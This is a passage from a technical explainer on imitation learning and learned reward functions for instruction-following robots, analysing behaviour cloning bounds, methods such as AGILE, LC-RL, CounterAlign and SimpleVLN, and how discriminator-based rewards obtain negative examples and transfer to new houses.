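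This is consistent with the older bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. If a clone goes wrong on 5% of 30-step routes and makes one mistake on each of those, its error rate per step is about 0.17%. If it gets every step of those routes wrong, the rate is 5%, but the mistakes no longer multiply, because the routes had already failed. Combining the high error rate of the second case with the multiplication of the first gives an estimate that is too pessimistic by a factor of T.

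The guarantee has several conditions:

- The network must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, which learning theorists call realisability.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as practically all current systems do. With a separate policy for each step, the amount to learn grows with T, and the horizon comes back into the bound.
- The total reward must stay bounded as tasks get longer, as it does when the only reward is 1 for reaching the fruit bowl. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T, though still not to T².
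- The expert must always take the same action in the same situation. With an expert who varies, halving the gap can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with T² in the worst case.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no algorithm with access to expert corrections can improve on these results in general. They construct special cases where corrections help a lot. In one, the expert's first move follows a complicated pattern that would take many demonstrations to learn, but any mistake in it is easy to repair on the next move. A learner with corrections can skip the pattern and learn only the repair. Foster and colleagues expect corrections to be useful in practice, and mention earlier work in which inverse reinforcement learning depended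 less on the horizon when the learner knew the dynamics or could practise.

In their experiments, they varied the length of a simulated walking task and an Atari game from 50 to 500 steps. The gap between the clone's performance and the expert's did not grow with length, and in the game it shrank. The gap did grow on a third task, closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex policy. The clone had the same network architecture as the expert in all the tests, so it could always represent the expert's policy. The tests therefore support the theorem but don't show how often its conditions hold.

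For instructions, realisability is the most doubtful condition. In Fu and colleagues' house environments, the expert planned with the full map, while the cloned policy received only four small images, the robot's direction and whether it was holding the object. Two squares with the same views can require different moves, so probably no policy with those inputs matches the expert. This may partly explain why cloning did badly there.

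New houses raise a further problem, because the theorem applies to new runs drawn from the same source as the demonstrations. We can treat the choice of house as part of that draw. But ten demonstrations in one house provide little evidence about another, so the effective n is closer to the number of houses than to the number of demonstrations, and Fu and colleagues had only 76 layouts in total.

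### When actions are continuous

The theorem also requires the clone to match the expert's actions exactly, which is possible for a discrete action like "turn left" but not for a continuous one like a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that in the continuous case a clone's error can grow exponentially with the horizon. For instance, a deviation of 1 millimetre that grew by 10% per step would reach about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and 14 metres after 100.

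Their result holds even for systems in which disturbances die out by themselves, and for experts who act smoothly and predictably. Imitation is difficult because the demonstrations can fit two different systems, and the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. In a simulation of such a system, sending no control signal eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

The result covers any algorithm that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning. Learning a reward therefore does not solve the problem by itself. Training in the environment or using its known dynamics can help. LC-RL, AGILE and LangGoalIRL each do one or the other, which is a point in their favour, although none of the three uses continuous actions.

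Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Action chunking, where the robot carries out several predicted actions before it looks again, also performed well in their simulations. Chunking probably gives a stable system time to damp an error before the policy reacts to it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on the same theory and studies chunking together with deliberately varied data.

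Diffusion policies, which turn random noise step by step into a sequence of actions, also did better than plain cloning. Robotics researchers had already adopted them for another reason. If half of the demonstrations pass a table on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to minimize squared distance from the demonstrated actions learns the average and drives into the table. A diffusion policy can learn both routes and pick one.

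### Cloning at scale

Vision-language-action models apply cloning to large collections of instructions and demonstrations. Yao and colleagues define them as models that handle language, images and robot actions in one architecture. Early examples such as RT-2 represent actions as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text, so they can learn to predict the expert's next action with the same training loss used for predicting the next word. Developers can start from a model that has already learned what a fruit bowl is from web text and images, and use the demonstrations mainly to teach it how to act. More recent models often produce continuous actions with diffusion or similar methods.

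In navigation, some of the best current systems clone first and then add other kinds of training. Hong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLN*, train general-purpose vision-language models without changing their architecture. Their main benchmark, R2R-CE, is a version of Room-to-Room in which the robot no longer jumps between fixed viewpoints but moves forward 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees at a time. The model receives the instruction, the current image and up to eight earlier ones, and predicts a chunk of actions. Training then has three stages:

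1. Cloning uses demonstrations from Room-to-Room (R2R), from the multilingual dataset RxR and from ScaleVLN, which adds machine-generated examples.
2. A variant of DAgger runs the cloned policy and compares its path with the reference path. If the two differ a lot, the expert's trajectory goes into the training data, and otherwise the policy's own does.
3. Reinforcement learning uses new tasks in the training buildings, with instructions written by another model. The reward is 1 if the robot stops within 3 metres of the goal and 0 otherwise.

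The table shows the percentage of successful runs in unseen buildings for Qwen3-VL 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. RxR-CE is the corresponding version of RxR.

| Training | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning on R2R | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| Cloning on R2R and RxR | 56.7 | 54.5 |
| Cloning on R2R, RxR and ScaleVLN | 57.9 | 55.3 |
| With DAgger data | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| With reinforcement learning | 73.8 | 75.1 |

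Cloning accounts for most of the final success rate. But adding two more datasets of demonstrations gained only 4.3 points on R2R-CE, while the DAgger data gained 7.5 and reinforcement learning another 8.4. We would expect this pattern if compounding errors matter in practice, but it isn't a clean test of the theory because the stages also differ in how much data and computation they add.

The choice of underlying model matters about as much as the later stages. Before reinforcement learning, success on R2R-CE was 59.1% with Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 69.2% with the newer Qwen3.5 9B. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5 9B reached 76.7% on R2R-CE and 80.1% on RxR-CE.

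Predicting actions in chunks instead of one at a time raised success from 45.6% to 53.6% in a smaller experiment. This may be because the model makes fewer decisions per route and so has fewer chances to go wrong. The theory about continuous control doesn't explain the gain, since the actions here are discrete.

Hong and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning without cloning first. It would probably have failed, since an untrained policy would almost never stop at the right place and earn a reward. All the practice took place in the training buildings, so the finished policy still needs no practice in a new building.

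The third stage uses a programmed reward, which takes a single line of code because the simulator knows where the goal is. SimpleVLN is therefore good evidence that a reward can improve a cloned policy, but it gives no evidence about learned rewards, which matter most for tasks where nobody can program the reward.

### Behaviour the expert never showed

In a cloned policy, log π(a | o, ℓ) resembles a score because it is high for actions the expert would probably take, but it doesn't measure whether those actions work. Suppose the expert always passes the table on the left, and the network gives passing on the right a probability of 1%. A robot that goes right and reaches the fruit bowl gets −4.6 for that step, while one that goes left and then stops short of the bowl gets about −0.01. After the right turn, the network is also scoring situations that appear in no demonstration.

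Training a new agent with log π as its reward does not help either. In the Q-iteration formulas of maximum-entropy IRL, this reward gives V(s) = 0 in every state, because the action probabilities add up to 1. Q(s, a) is then log π(a | o, ℓ), and the resulting policy is exp(Q − V) = π, which is the clone itself, whatever the dynamics are. If the clone keeps driving into a locked door in a new house, an agent that practises there with this reward will learn to do the same. Hong and colleagues' agent could improve on its demonstrations through practice because the simulator provided a separate test of success.

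## Where the negative examples come from

Unlike a cloned policy, a learned reward needs examples of failure. The training data contain only successes, so the failures must come from elsewhere. LC-RL gets them from the places its own model would visit, and the parser of Williams and colleagues uses the state before the robot acted. Other methods treat the agent's attempts or the opening frames of a demonstration as failures, or pair a good demonstration with the wrong instruction.

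The negative labels take little effort to produce because nobody has to check them, but some are wrong as a result. The sources differ in which mistakes they train the reward to detect and in when they mislabel correct behaviour as failure.

### When the agent starts to succeed

AGILE takes its negative examples from the states the agent visits while it tries to follow an instruction. At the start of training, nearly all of these are failures. As the agent improves, they also include its successes, which are false negatives.

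Suppose an instruction has four goal states, all equally common in the dataset, and the agent spends half of its time in one of them and the other half in unfinished states. If the discriminator trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives, its best possible rating for a state is

D(s, ℓ) = p_data(s) / (p_data(s) + p_agent(s)),

where p_data(s) is the state's share of the positives and p_agent(s) its share of the negatives. For the goal state that the agent has learned to reach, this gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3. AGILE only pays a reward when D is above 0.5, so the agent earns nothing for a correct result.

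The other three goal states still have a rating of 1, so the agent has an incentive to abandon its correct arrangement and build a different one, until that one fills the buffer and loses its reward too. In general, the best discriminator rewards a state only if that state makes up a larger share of the positives than of the negatives. An agent that always completes a task in the same way is especially likely to lose its reward.

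To prevent this, Bahdanau and colleagues rank the states in the buffer by the discriminator's rating and discard the highest-rated ones. They use only the lowest-rated share, ρ, as negatives. In the example, the correct state is rated only 1/3, but the unfinished states are rated even lower, so the filter removes the correct state first. With ρ = 75%, the filter removes half of the agent's successes. The other half make up a third of the remaining negatives, so the correct state's rating is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.33) ≈ 0.43 and the agent still gets no reward. With ρ at 50% or less, the filter removes all the successes and the rating rises to 1.

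In preliminary experiments, using the whole buffer clearly kept the discriminator from learning a correct reward. The best setting was ρ = 25%, which discards three quarters of the states and kept the agent's performance stable. With larger values, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million of the 500 million training steps.

Discarding so much is not very wasteful, because an agent that reaches the goal after eight steps of a 30-step episode and stays put spends 73% of its time in a goal state. Early in training, however, almost everything the filter discards is a real failure. The discriminator would learn the most from these failures because it rates them too highly. This is probably why larger values of ρ worked better at first.

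Lowering ρ as the agent improves might combine the advantages of both, but AGILE keeps it fixed. Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning ρ for each task, which is easy when there is a programmed reward to check the results against, but much harder on the tasks for which someone would want to learn a reward.

The measured errors don't quite fit the false-negative explanation. In the four-state example, the discriminator wrongly rejects a correct state, but in the experiments it rarely did so at any setting. When ρ was too large, it instead accepted a growing number of incorrect states. A neural network cannot set each state's rating separately, so contradictory labels may have damaged its ratings in less predictable ways.

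### Treating the agent's states as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe a problem with using the agent's states as negative examples. Once the agent succeeds, its states look much like the expert's, but the discriminator is still trained to tell them apart, so it may rely on features unrelated to the task, such as the lighting. They propose treating the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and training the discriminator to separate success from failure instead of expert from agent.

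This requires an estimate of the loss on the agent's failures without knowing which states those are. Let η be the share of successes among the agent's states. Any average over all the agent's states is then η times the average over its successes plus 1 − η times the average over its failures. If the agent's successes resemble the expert's examples, the expert's examples can stand in for them:

(1 − η) E_fail[−log(1 − D)] = E_agent[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)].

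Everything on the right-hand side can be computed from the data. The full training loss is

L = η E_expert[−log D] + max(0, E_agent[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)]).

The max sets a floor of zero on the estimated loss on failures. The real loss cannot be negative, but a large network can push the estimate below zero by overfitting. Xu and Denil took this floor from earlier work on classification, though in practice they let the estimate fall slightly below zero.

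In the four-state example, η is 0.5. Suppose the discriminator is almost perfect, rating all four goal states 0.99 and the unfinished states 0. AGILE's loss without the filter is then about 2.3, because half of the negatives are rated 0.99. Lowering the rating of the agent's favourite goal state to 1/3 reduces the loss to about 0.5, so training moves the discriminator towards a wrong rating. With the positive-unlabelled loss, the original ratings give a loss of 0.005, and lowering that one rating increases it to 0.14.

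Without the floor, the wrong rating in this example would have a loss of about −1.4, and training would favour it. This happens because the agent's successes are all of one kind, while the expert's are spread over four, so the expert's examples are a poor substitute for the agent's successes. Agents that settle into one way of doing a task will often violate the assumption that this substitution works.

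Xu and Denil tested the method on a standard benchmark and two robot manipulation tasks with camera images as input. They report that it beat a robust version of GAIL by a large margin. Their discriminator doesn't take an instruction as input, so these results support the treatment of the agent's states but don't show how well it works with language instructions.

This approach also requires choosing η, which is much the same problem as choosing ρ. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same approach and sets η to 0.5 throughout. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, that value subtracts too much, and the discriminator can rate some failures highly without penalty. At a 90% success rate, it subtracts too little, and the loss again penalises correct ratings.

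Instructions make η or ρ harder to choose, because an agent may have mastered "go to the cup" while still failing at "move the cup to the bed". A single value for all instructions would be too low for some and too high for others. AGILE's filter would probably discard mostly states from the easy instructions, where most of the successes are, but it could still discard the most useful failures from a hard instruction.

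### The opening frames of a demonstration

A demonstration also provides negative examples, because it begins before the task is done. *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki, 2018) uses this to learn rewards from video. People wore a camera and a microphone on their heads and described what they were doing while they moved household objects. Speech recognition software turned the narration into text, and each new sentence marked the start of a demonstration. The first few frames of each demonstration served as negative examples and the last few as positive ones.

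A parser splits a description such as "the orange is in the bowl" into two objects and a relation. Existing object detectors find the orange and the bowl, and a small network then scores the relation from the positions and sizes of the two objects in the picture. Tung and colleagues trained this last part on the videos, with the loss

L = Σ max(0, S(early frame) − S(late frame)),

where S is the score and the sum runs over all pairs of an early and a late frame. The loss is positive whenever an early frame scores higher than a late one. (This version follows their description in words; the printed formula has the two scores the other way round.)

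These negatives are useful because they show the same orange, bowl and table as the positives, with only the arrangement changed. If the negatives were random photographs, a detector could do well just by checking whether the picture contains an orange, and it would then reward an agent for leaving the orange next to the bowl.

Tung and colleagues tested the detector on simulated images of four relations, half of which matched the description. The table shows its accuracy.

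| Training | in | behind | left | right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Photographs, with random negatives | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Videos, with early frames as negatives | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

This is a large improvement for about ten minutes of video. The 0.50 on every relation is what a detector would score by giving the same answer for all images, so the detector apparently learned nothing about arrangements from the random negatives. But the comparison changes two things, because the random negatives came from a photograph dataset and the early frames came from the videos. Some of the improvement may be due to the videos' positive examples.

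Early frames mostly show tasks that nobody has started yet. They include few failed attempts, such as an orange balanced on the rim of the bowl, although an agent will produce many of these. People tend to demonstrate related tasks one after another, which helps. If someone moves the orange to the left of the bowl and then to the right, the second demonstration begins with the orange on the left, so its first frame serves as a failed attempt at "right".

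Tung and colleagues then used the detector to train a simulated robot arm to put objects into containers. The arm succeeded in 88% of trials with familiar objects, compared with 96% when it trained on the true reward. With new objects, the figures were 50% and 78%. The detector classified 95% of test images correctly for "put the orange inside the bowl", so even a fairly accurate reward led to a worse policy. A yes-or-no reward was too sparse for the arm to learn from, so the system rendered many possible arrangements, picked the one the detector scored highest and rewarded the arm for getting closer to it. A scoring mistake could therefore send the arm towards the wrong target, which may have widened the gap in success rates.

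### Attaching the wrong instruction to a good demonstration

An agent's early attempts often look clumsy, and a discriminator can learn to reject them without using the instruction. Pairing demonstrations with the wrong instructions removes this shortcut. Suppose the dataset contains demonstrations of "put the bottle on the rack" and "put the bottle in the cabinet". If we swap the two instructions, the movements are still skilful, so the discriminator can only detect the mismatch by comparing the movement with the instruction. If each demonstration appears once with the right instruction and once with the wrong one, a discriminator that ignores the instruction can do no better than rate every pair at 0.5.

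A swapped instruction can also happen to fit the demonstration. While the arm is reaching for the bottle, its movement is correct whether the bottle is going to the rack or the cabinet. Two instructions may also be different wordings of the same request. Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) point out in *CounterAlign* that this problem affects contrastive learning, a common technique that treats every other pairing in a batch of training data as a negative.

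CounterAlign is a method for improving vision-language-action models without collecting new data. It starts from π0.5, an existing model of this type, and trains two discriminators. Both receive an instruction, an observation and a chunk of upcoming actions.

The adversarial discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, as in GAIL. The policy only predicts actions for situations in the dataset, so no robot has to carry them out. This discriminator responds to small deviations from the expert's movements. Xu and Denil's objection applies here, because the policy's actions are labeled as negatives even when they are good.

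The relabelling discriminator learns whether the actions suit the instruction. Its positives also come from the dataset, and Kondoh and colleagues construct the other examples in three ways:

- They replace the instruction and keep the observation and actions. These examples are negatives.
- They replace the actions and keep the instruction and observation. These are negatives too.
- They replace both. The new actions come from a demonstration of the new instruction, at a moment when the robot was in a similar pose. The combination may well be correct, so these examples count as unlabelled, and the discriminator trains on them with a positive-unlabelled loss.

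CounterAlign creates negative examples using only replacement instructions that are moderately similar to the original. The discriminator learns little from instructions that are too different, and ones that are too similar may be correct. The method measures similarity by comparing the instructions' demonstrations, not their wording. For a given moment in a demonstration, it finds the best match in the other instruction's demonstrations and multiplies the similarity of the observations by the similarity of the actions.

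The upper limit on similarity is a sensible way to avoid swaps that happen to be true. While the arm reaches for the bottle, the cabinet demonstrations contain almost the same moment, so the similarity exceeds the limit and the swap does not become a negative. When the arm moves towards the rack, the closest match is less similar, and the swap can be used as a negative.

The scores are heuristics, though. The action score multiplies the cosine similarities of the steps in a chunk. Ten steps with a similarity of 0.95 each give only 0.60, so the limits must suit the chunk's length. As written, the formula would also give two exactly opposite movements the same score as two identical ones if the number of steps is even, because the minus signs cancel.

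The reward combines the two discriminators:

r = (1 − w) log D_adv + w log D_rel,

with a weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.5 and the arm moves smoothly towards the cabinet when the instruction mentions the rack. The adversarial discriminator might give this a rating of 0.9 and the relabelling discriminator 0.2, for a reward of −0.86. If both ratings were 0.9, the reward would be −0.11.

The policy learns from this reward by cloning the recorded actions, without trial and error. Another network uses the rewards to estimate each action's advantage A, which is how much better the action is than what the policy could expect on average in that situation. Cloning then weights each example by exp(βA). With β = 1, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.65, and one with −0.5 gets 0.61. The policy still imitates only what the expert did, and the negative examples only affect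 how much each recorded action counts. Kondoh and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on relabelled examples, but this did not consistently help.

### What the swapped pairs add

Kondoh and colleagues trained the policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and tested it on LIBERO-PRO, which alters those tasks by changing how the objects look, moving them, rewording the instruction or asking for a different task. The table shows success rates in per cent for the two hardest changes, averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. Each row adds something to the one above.

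| Training | Objects moved | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 26.8 | 24.8 |
| Adversarial discriminator only | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| With swapped instructions or actions as negatives | 41.0 | 35.8 |
| With both swapped, as unlabelled examples | 37.5 | 40.5 |
| With similar instructions swapped in the advantage estimate | 40.8 | 41.0 |

When objects had moved, most of the improvement came from the adversarial discriminator, before any swapping. The swaps helped mainly when the task was different, where they raised success by another ten points. We would expect this, since the robot then has to follow the instruction instead of repeating a familiar movement. Each average is over about 400 trials, so a gap of three or four points could easily be chance, but a gap of ten probably isn't, at least for these trained models.

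The third row also includes a term that discourages the relabelling discriminator from giving ratings close to 0 or 1. Without this term, success on different tasks was 31.8%, hardly better than with no swaps. The discriminator can apparently learn to separate the swapped pairs so confidently that its ratings are no longer useful as a reward.

The other two changes showed little benefit. Success with reworded instructions was already 94.5%, which left little room for improvement, and rose to 96.8%. Success with objects that looked different fell from 86% to 81%. Kondoh and colleagues suggest that a policy can often handle both changes by repeating movements from the training data.

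CounterAlign was also tested on a real robot, the TX-G2, with 1,198 demonstrations of four household tasks. Each task has several steps, such as picking up a spoon and placing it in a bowl. In ten trials, with the objects in slightly or very different positions, CounterAlign did better than cloning on all four tasks. It completed 63% of the steps on average, compared with 48% for cloning. The largest gain was in placing dishes in a rack, from 60% to 85%. With so few trials, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the simulations.

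On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the advantage almost disappeared. The robot had to complete up to five tasks in a row in an environment it had not been trained on, and completed 4.03 on average, compared with 3.93 for cloning. CALVIN has about six times as much data per task as LIBERO, and the data are more varied. Kondoh and colleagues argue that cloning already generalises well from data like these. Swapped pairs therefore seem most useful when demonstrations are scarce.

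Negative examples reduce the number of demonstrations needed but require more computation. CounterAlign trains 12.7 billion parameters and needs at least five H200 processors, while cloning trains 3.4 billion and needs one. Both methods produce a policy of the same size, so the robot needs no extra hardware.

### When the text gives away the label

CounterAlign takes all its swapped instructions from the dataset. LangGoalIRL instead uses a model to write new instructions for the agent's own paths, and this can create a different shortcut.

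When LangGoalIRL used the generator only to describe agent paths that were added to the positive examples, success in the training buildings fell from 0.449 to 0.427. Half of the discriminator's positives then had generated instructions, and none of its negatives did. Zhou and Small found that the discriminator could easily identify the generated instructions and gave them high rewards whatever the agent did.

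The generator's other two uses also affect where its text appears. The extra descriptions of the expert's paths join the positives, and because the agent draws tasks from them too, its attempts join the negatives. When the agent practises on the descriptions of its own earlier paths, those attempts also count as negatives. Zhou and Small tested the combinations:

| Use of the generator | Generated text appears in | Success |
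|---|---|---|
| None | Neither | 0.449 |
| Agent's paths as positives | Positives only | 0.427 |
| Practice on descriptions of the agent's paths | Negatives only | 0.399 |
| Extra descriptions of expert paths | Both | 0.450 |
| Practice, and extra descriptions | Both | 0.444 |
| Agent's paths as positives, and practice | Both | 0.503 |
| Agent's paths as positives, and extra descriptions | Both | 0.504 |
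| All three | Both | 0.530 |

The two results clearly below the base method are the ones where generated text appears under only one label, positive or negative. Zhou and Small say the 0.399 arose because the discriminator could not generalise to the generated instructions. The table suggests a more specific reason. With practice alone, every generated instruction in the discriminator's training data had a negative label, so the discriminator could learn that generated text means failure.

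Using generated text in both the positive and negative examples removes the shortcut but doesn't improve the reward by itself. The extra descriptions gave 0.450 alone and 0.444 with practice. The large gains appeared only when the agent's own paths were also among the positives. Each of those paths is a positive example for an instruction that a model wrote to match it, and a negative example for its original instruction. Together, the two examples resemble a swapped pair in CounterAlign, except that the path comes from the agent and the matching instruction from a model.

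These extra positives can also mislead the discriminator. If the agent wanders through two unnecessary rooms and the generated description leaves them out, the discriminator would learn that the detour is a good way to follow the instruction. The results suggest that the benefits outweigh such errors in Room-to-Room, but they might not with a generator that makes more mistakes.

The shortcut hurt performance most when the policy also trained on the relabelled paths. Zhou and Small combined relabelled positives with hindsight experience replay, which also gives the policy the agent's old paths with their new descriptions. The discriminator overestimated the rewards for all these paths, and success fell to 0.101. When they added the extra descriptions, so that generated text also appeared among the negatives, the same combination reached 0.491.

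## Whether the learned reward works in new environments

A learned reward can separate success from failure in every training house and still send a robot to the wrong place in a new one. The main argument for learning rewards is that they should fail less often in new houses than cloned actions do, because the goal of an instruction changes less between houses than the actions needed to reach it. To test this, researchers have to freeze the learned reward and let an agent plan or train with it in a new environment. Fu and colleagues ran such a test with LC-RL, and Bahdanau and colleagues ran a smaller one with AGILE.

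### LC-RL in 76 simulated houses

Fu and colleagues made grid environments from 76 house layouts in SUNCG, a large collection of 3D indoor scenes. They defined 1,413 tasks, 697 for navigation and 716 for picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. A program generated the commands from two templates, "go to X" and "move X to Y", so only the names vary within each template. The robot has 30 steps to finish a task and can pick up an object from up to a metre away. The reward network receives the command and images with labelled pixels.

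The training set contains 1,004 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Another 236 tasks take place in the same houses but combine objects and places in new ways, so they test whether the network understands new commands. The remaining 173 tasks are in houses that don't appear in the training set, where the network also has to recognise familiar objects in unfamiliar rooms. Fu and colleagues froze each learned reward and used Q-iteration to compute its best policy in each house.

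The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by LC-RL and four alternatives, averaged over three training runs. The cloning baseline uses LC-RL's network with two extra inputs and learns to predict the optimal action probabilities. AGILE trains its agent with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while GAIL with exact planning uses Q-iteration. Reward regression trains a network on the correct reward for every state. Nobody would have that information in practice, so the reward regression score serves as an upper bound for the other reward learners.

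| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL with exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Regression on the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

In new houses, LC-RL completed more than four times as many tasks as cloning. But cloning was already far behind in training, so the totals alone aren't enough to conclude that a reward transfers better. The navigation tasks are a cleaner comparison because the two methods were fairly close in training, where cloning completed 61.6% and LC-RL 69.7%. In new houses, cloning fell to 17.2% and LC-RL to 39.4%.

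AGILE's success rate fell the least. It never learned the pick-and-place tasks, but it completed 30.6% of the navigation tasks in new houses, well ahead of cloning. Fu and colleagues attribute its low overall success rates to the difficulty of learning a reward while the agent is still learning by trial and error. GAIL with exact planning avoids that difficulty, so it is a fairer test of whether a discriminator's output transfers. It matched LC-RL in training, stayed close on new tasks, and fell 8 points behind in new houses.

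Those 8 points are about 14 of the 173 tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly over the layouts, all 173 come from only about nine houses, and one or two unusual houses could account for much of the difference. So the result is consistent with the theoretical objection to discriminators, but it isn't strong evidence for it.

A new house differs from the training houses in both layout and appearance. Reward regression helps to separate the two effects, because its network is trained on the correct reward and doesn't have to infer it from behaviour. Between new tasks in familiar houses and tasks in new houses, scores fell by 8.4 points for regression, 15.5 for LC-RL and 21.5 for GAIL. Perhaps half of LC-RL's drop therefore comes from misreading unfamiliar scenes. More varied training images might reduce that part without changing how LC-RL infers the reward.

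In the pick-and-place tasks, LC-RL often rewarded the robot for reaching the destination without putting the object down, so the policy that maximizes this reward need not put it down. The scores only partly support Fu and colleagues' view that this error is reflected in worse results on pick-and-place than on navigation. LC-RL scored lower on pick-and-place in new houses (32.1% against 39.4%) but higher on new tasks in familiar houses (56.7% against 47.8%). Regression did better on pick-and-place than on navigation in all three groups. If regression used the same images as LC-RL, the images usually contain enough information to tell whether the object is in place, and the error comes from how LC-RL learns.

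### Without a map of the house

All of these scores for learned rewards rely on Q-iteration, which needs a complete map of the test house. LC-RL is meant to produce rewards that also work in unmapped houses, so Fu and colleagues also trained a new agent on each frozen reward with DQN, which learns by trial and error. The agent received its position, its direction and whether it was holding the object.

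| Reward and method of finding a policy | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL, exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| LC-RL, DQN | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| LC-RL, DQN with shaping | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Regression, exact planning | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| Regression, DQN | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Regression, DQN with shaping | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |

Without shaping, LC-RL lost its advantage over cloning, completing 8.0% of tasks in new houses compared with 8.5% for cloning. The agent hardly ever received the reward it was supposed to learn from, because it explored by occasionally taking a random action, and random movement almost never completes a task within 30 steps. A better reward would hardly have helped, since regression on the true reward reached only 9.2%. DQN did just as badly in the training houses, so the new houses were not the problem either.

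To show how much of the failure came from exploration, Fu and colleagues added a shaping term that works like AIRL's h and uses the best achievable return from each state. With a true reward of 10 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, a step towards the goal from 20 steps away earns a shaping reward of about 0, and a step away earns about −0.16. The agent no longer has to find the goal by chance, because every wrong step is penalised immediately. But computing these values requires knowing the dynamics, and anyone who knows them could plan the route directly, so this shaping is a diagnostic tool and not a practical solution.

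With shaping, regression rose to 57.5% in new houses, not far below its score with exact planning, while LC-RL reached only 14.9%. Exploration is therefore much of the problem for both, but LC-RL's reward is also harder to learn from.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is noise in the learned rewards, which show small false peaks when plotted. For "move the fruit bowl to the bathroom", the reward was high in the bathroom once the bowl was there, but also slightly raised around the bowl's original position. Maximum-entropy IRL does little to remove such peaks because they barely change the best route as long as the reward at the goal is much larger.

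Suppose the learned reward is 10 at the fruit bowl and, by mistake, 0.1 next to the sofa where the robot starts. Staying by the sofa for 30 steps would earn about 2.6, while a 20-step walk to the bowl would earn 8.2, so a planner goes to the bowl. An agent that has never reached the bowl has received only the sofa's reward, so it learns to stay there. Shaping doesn't necessarily fix this. In the example above, a false reward of 0.2 on the next square would outweigh the 0.16 penalty for stepping away from the goal. Regression trains the network to output exactly 0 at the sofa, which probably explains why the rewards from regression looked cleaner.

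Fu and colleagues' experiment shows that the learned reward transfers to new houses well enough for a planner with a map, but that a simple agent without a map cannot use it. They believe that LC-RL would perform well with proper exploration, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it.

### Changing the physics but not the pictures

Bahdanau and colleagues tested whether AGILE's discriminator is reusable. They trained the policy and the discriminator together on GridLU-Relations as usual, then changed the physics so that the agent could no longer move red squares. The grid looked the same as before, so the test isolates the effect of a change in dynamics. The agent already knew how to carry out most instructions when the physics changed, which made exploration much easier.

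The agent could still carry out almost all of the instructions. To get a red square directly above a blue circle, for instance, it can leave the square where it is and put the circle underneath. But an agent that has learned to carry the square will keep trying to pick it up. On instructions that mention a red square, success fell from 98% to 52%. Bahdanau and colleagues then froze the discriminator and trained the policy further in the changed environment, using the discriminator's output as the only reward, and success rose to 69.3%.

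The agent recovered 17 of the 46 points it had lost, without new goal states or a programmed reward. The discriminator had evidently learned to recognise the result and not just the usual way of reaching it. A frozen discriminator cannot correct its mistakes when an agent starts to exploit them, but a programmed test measured the success rate, so the agent improved even if it exploited some mistakes.

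Bahdanau and colleagues take the result to confirm that knowledge of "what" generalises better than knowledge of "how", which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The policy that reached 52% had no chance to adapt, while the one that reached 69.3% had extra practice, so we can't use the two figures to directly compare what the policy and the discriminator had learned. Giving a second agent the same practice with the true reward would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the discriminator and how much to the difficulty of unlearning old behaviour.

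LangGoalIRL's practice in unseen buildings also improved its agent, but the discriminator kept training there, so that experiment doesn't test a fixed reward.

### Why a perfect discriminator forgets the goal

Theory helps to explain why some learned rewards should transfer better than others. For each state and action, the output of GAIL's best possible discriminator depends only on the agent's and the expert's occupancies:

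D = ρ_agent / (ρ_agent + ρ_expert).

Once the agent matches the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere they go. The reward −log D is then about 0.69 for every step, whether the agent is in the kitchen or the hall. A new agent trained on this reward would have no reason to go anywhere in particular. If episodes ended at the goal, it would do best to avoid the goal, because each further step earns another 0.69.

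In places that neither the agent nor the expert visits, both occupancies are zero, so the formula gives no value and the network's output depends on how it happens to generalise. A different floor plan can easily put a robot in such a situation, for instance facing a corner of the living room that no sensible route passed in the training houses.

The discriminators in LC-RL's experiment clearly didn't end up with a flat reward, because exact planning on their rewards completed 66.9% of the training tasks. A single network handling 1,004 tasks, with ten demonstrations of each, probably never matches the experts exactly, and the remaining mismatch contains information about the goal.

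### When an adversarial reward survives a change in dynamics

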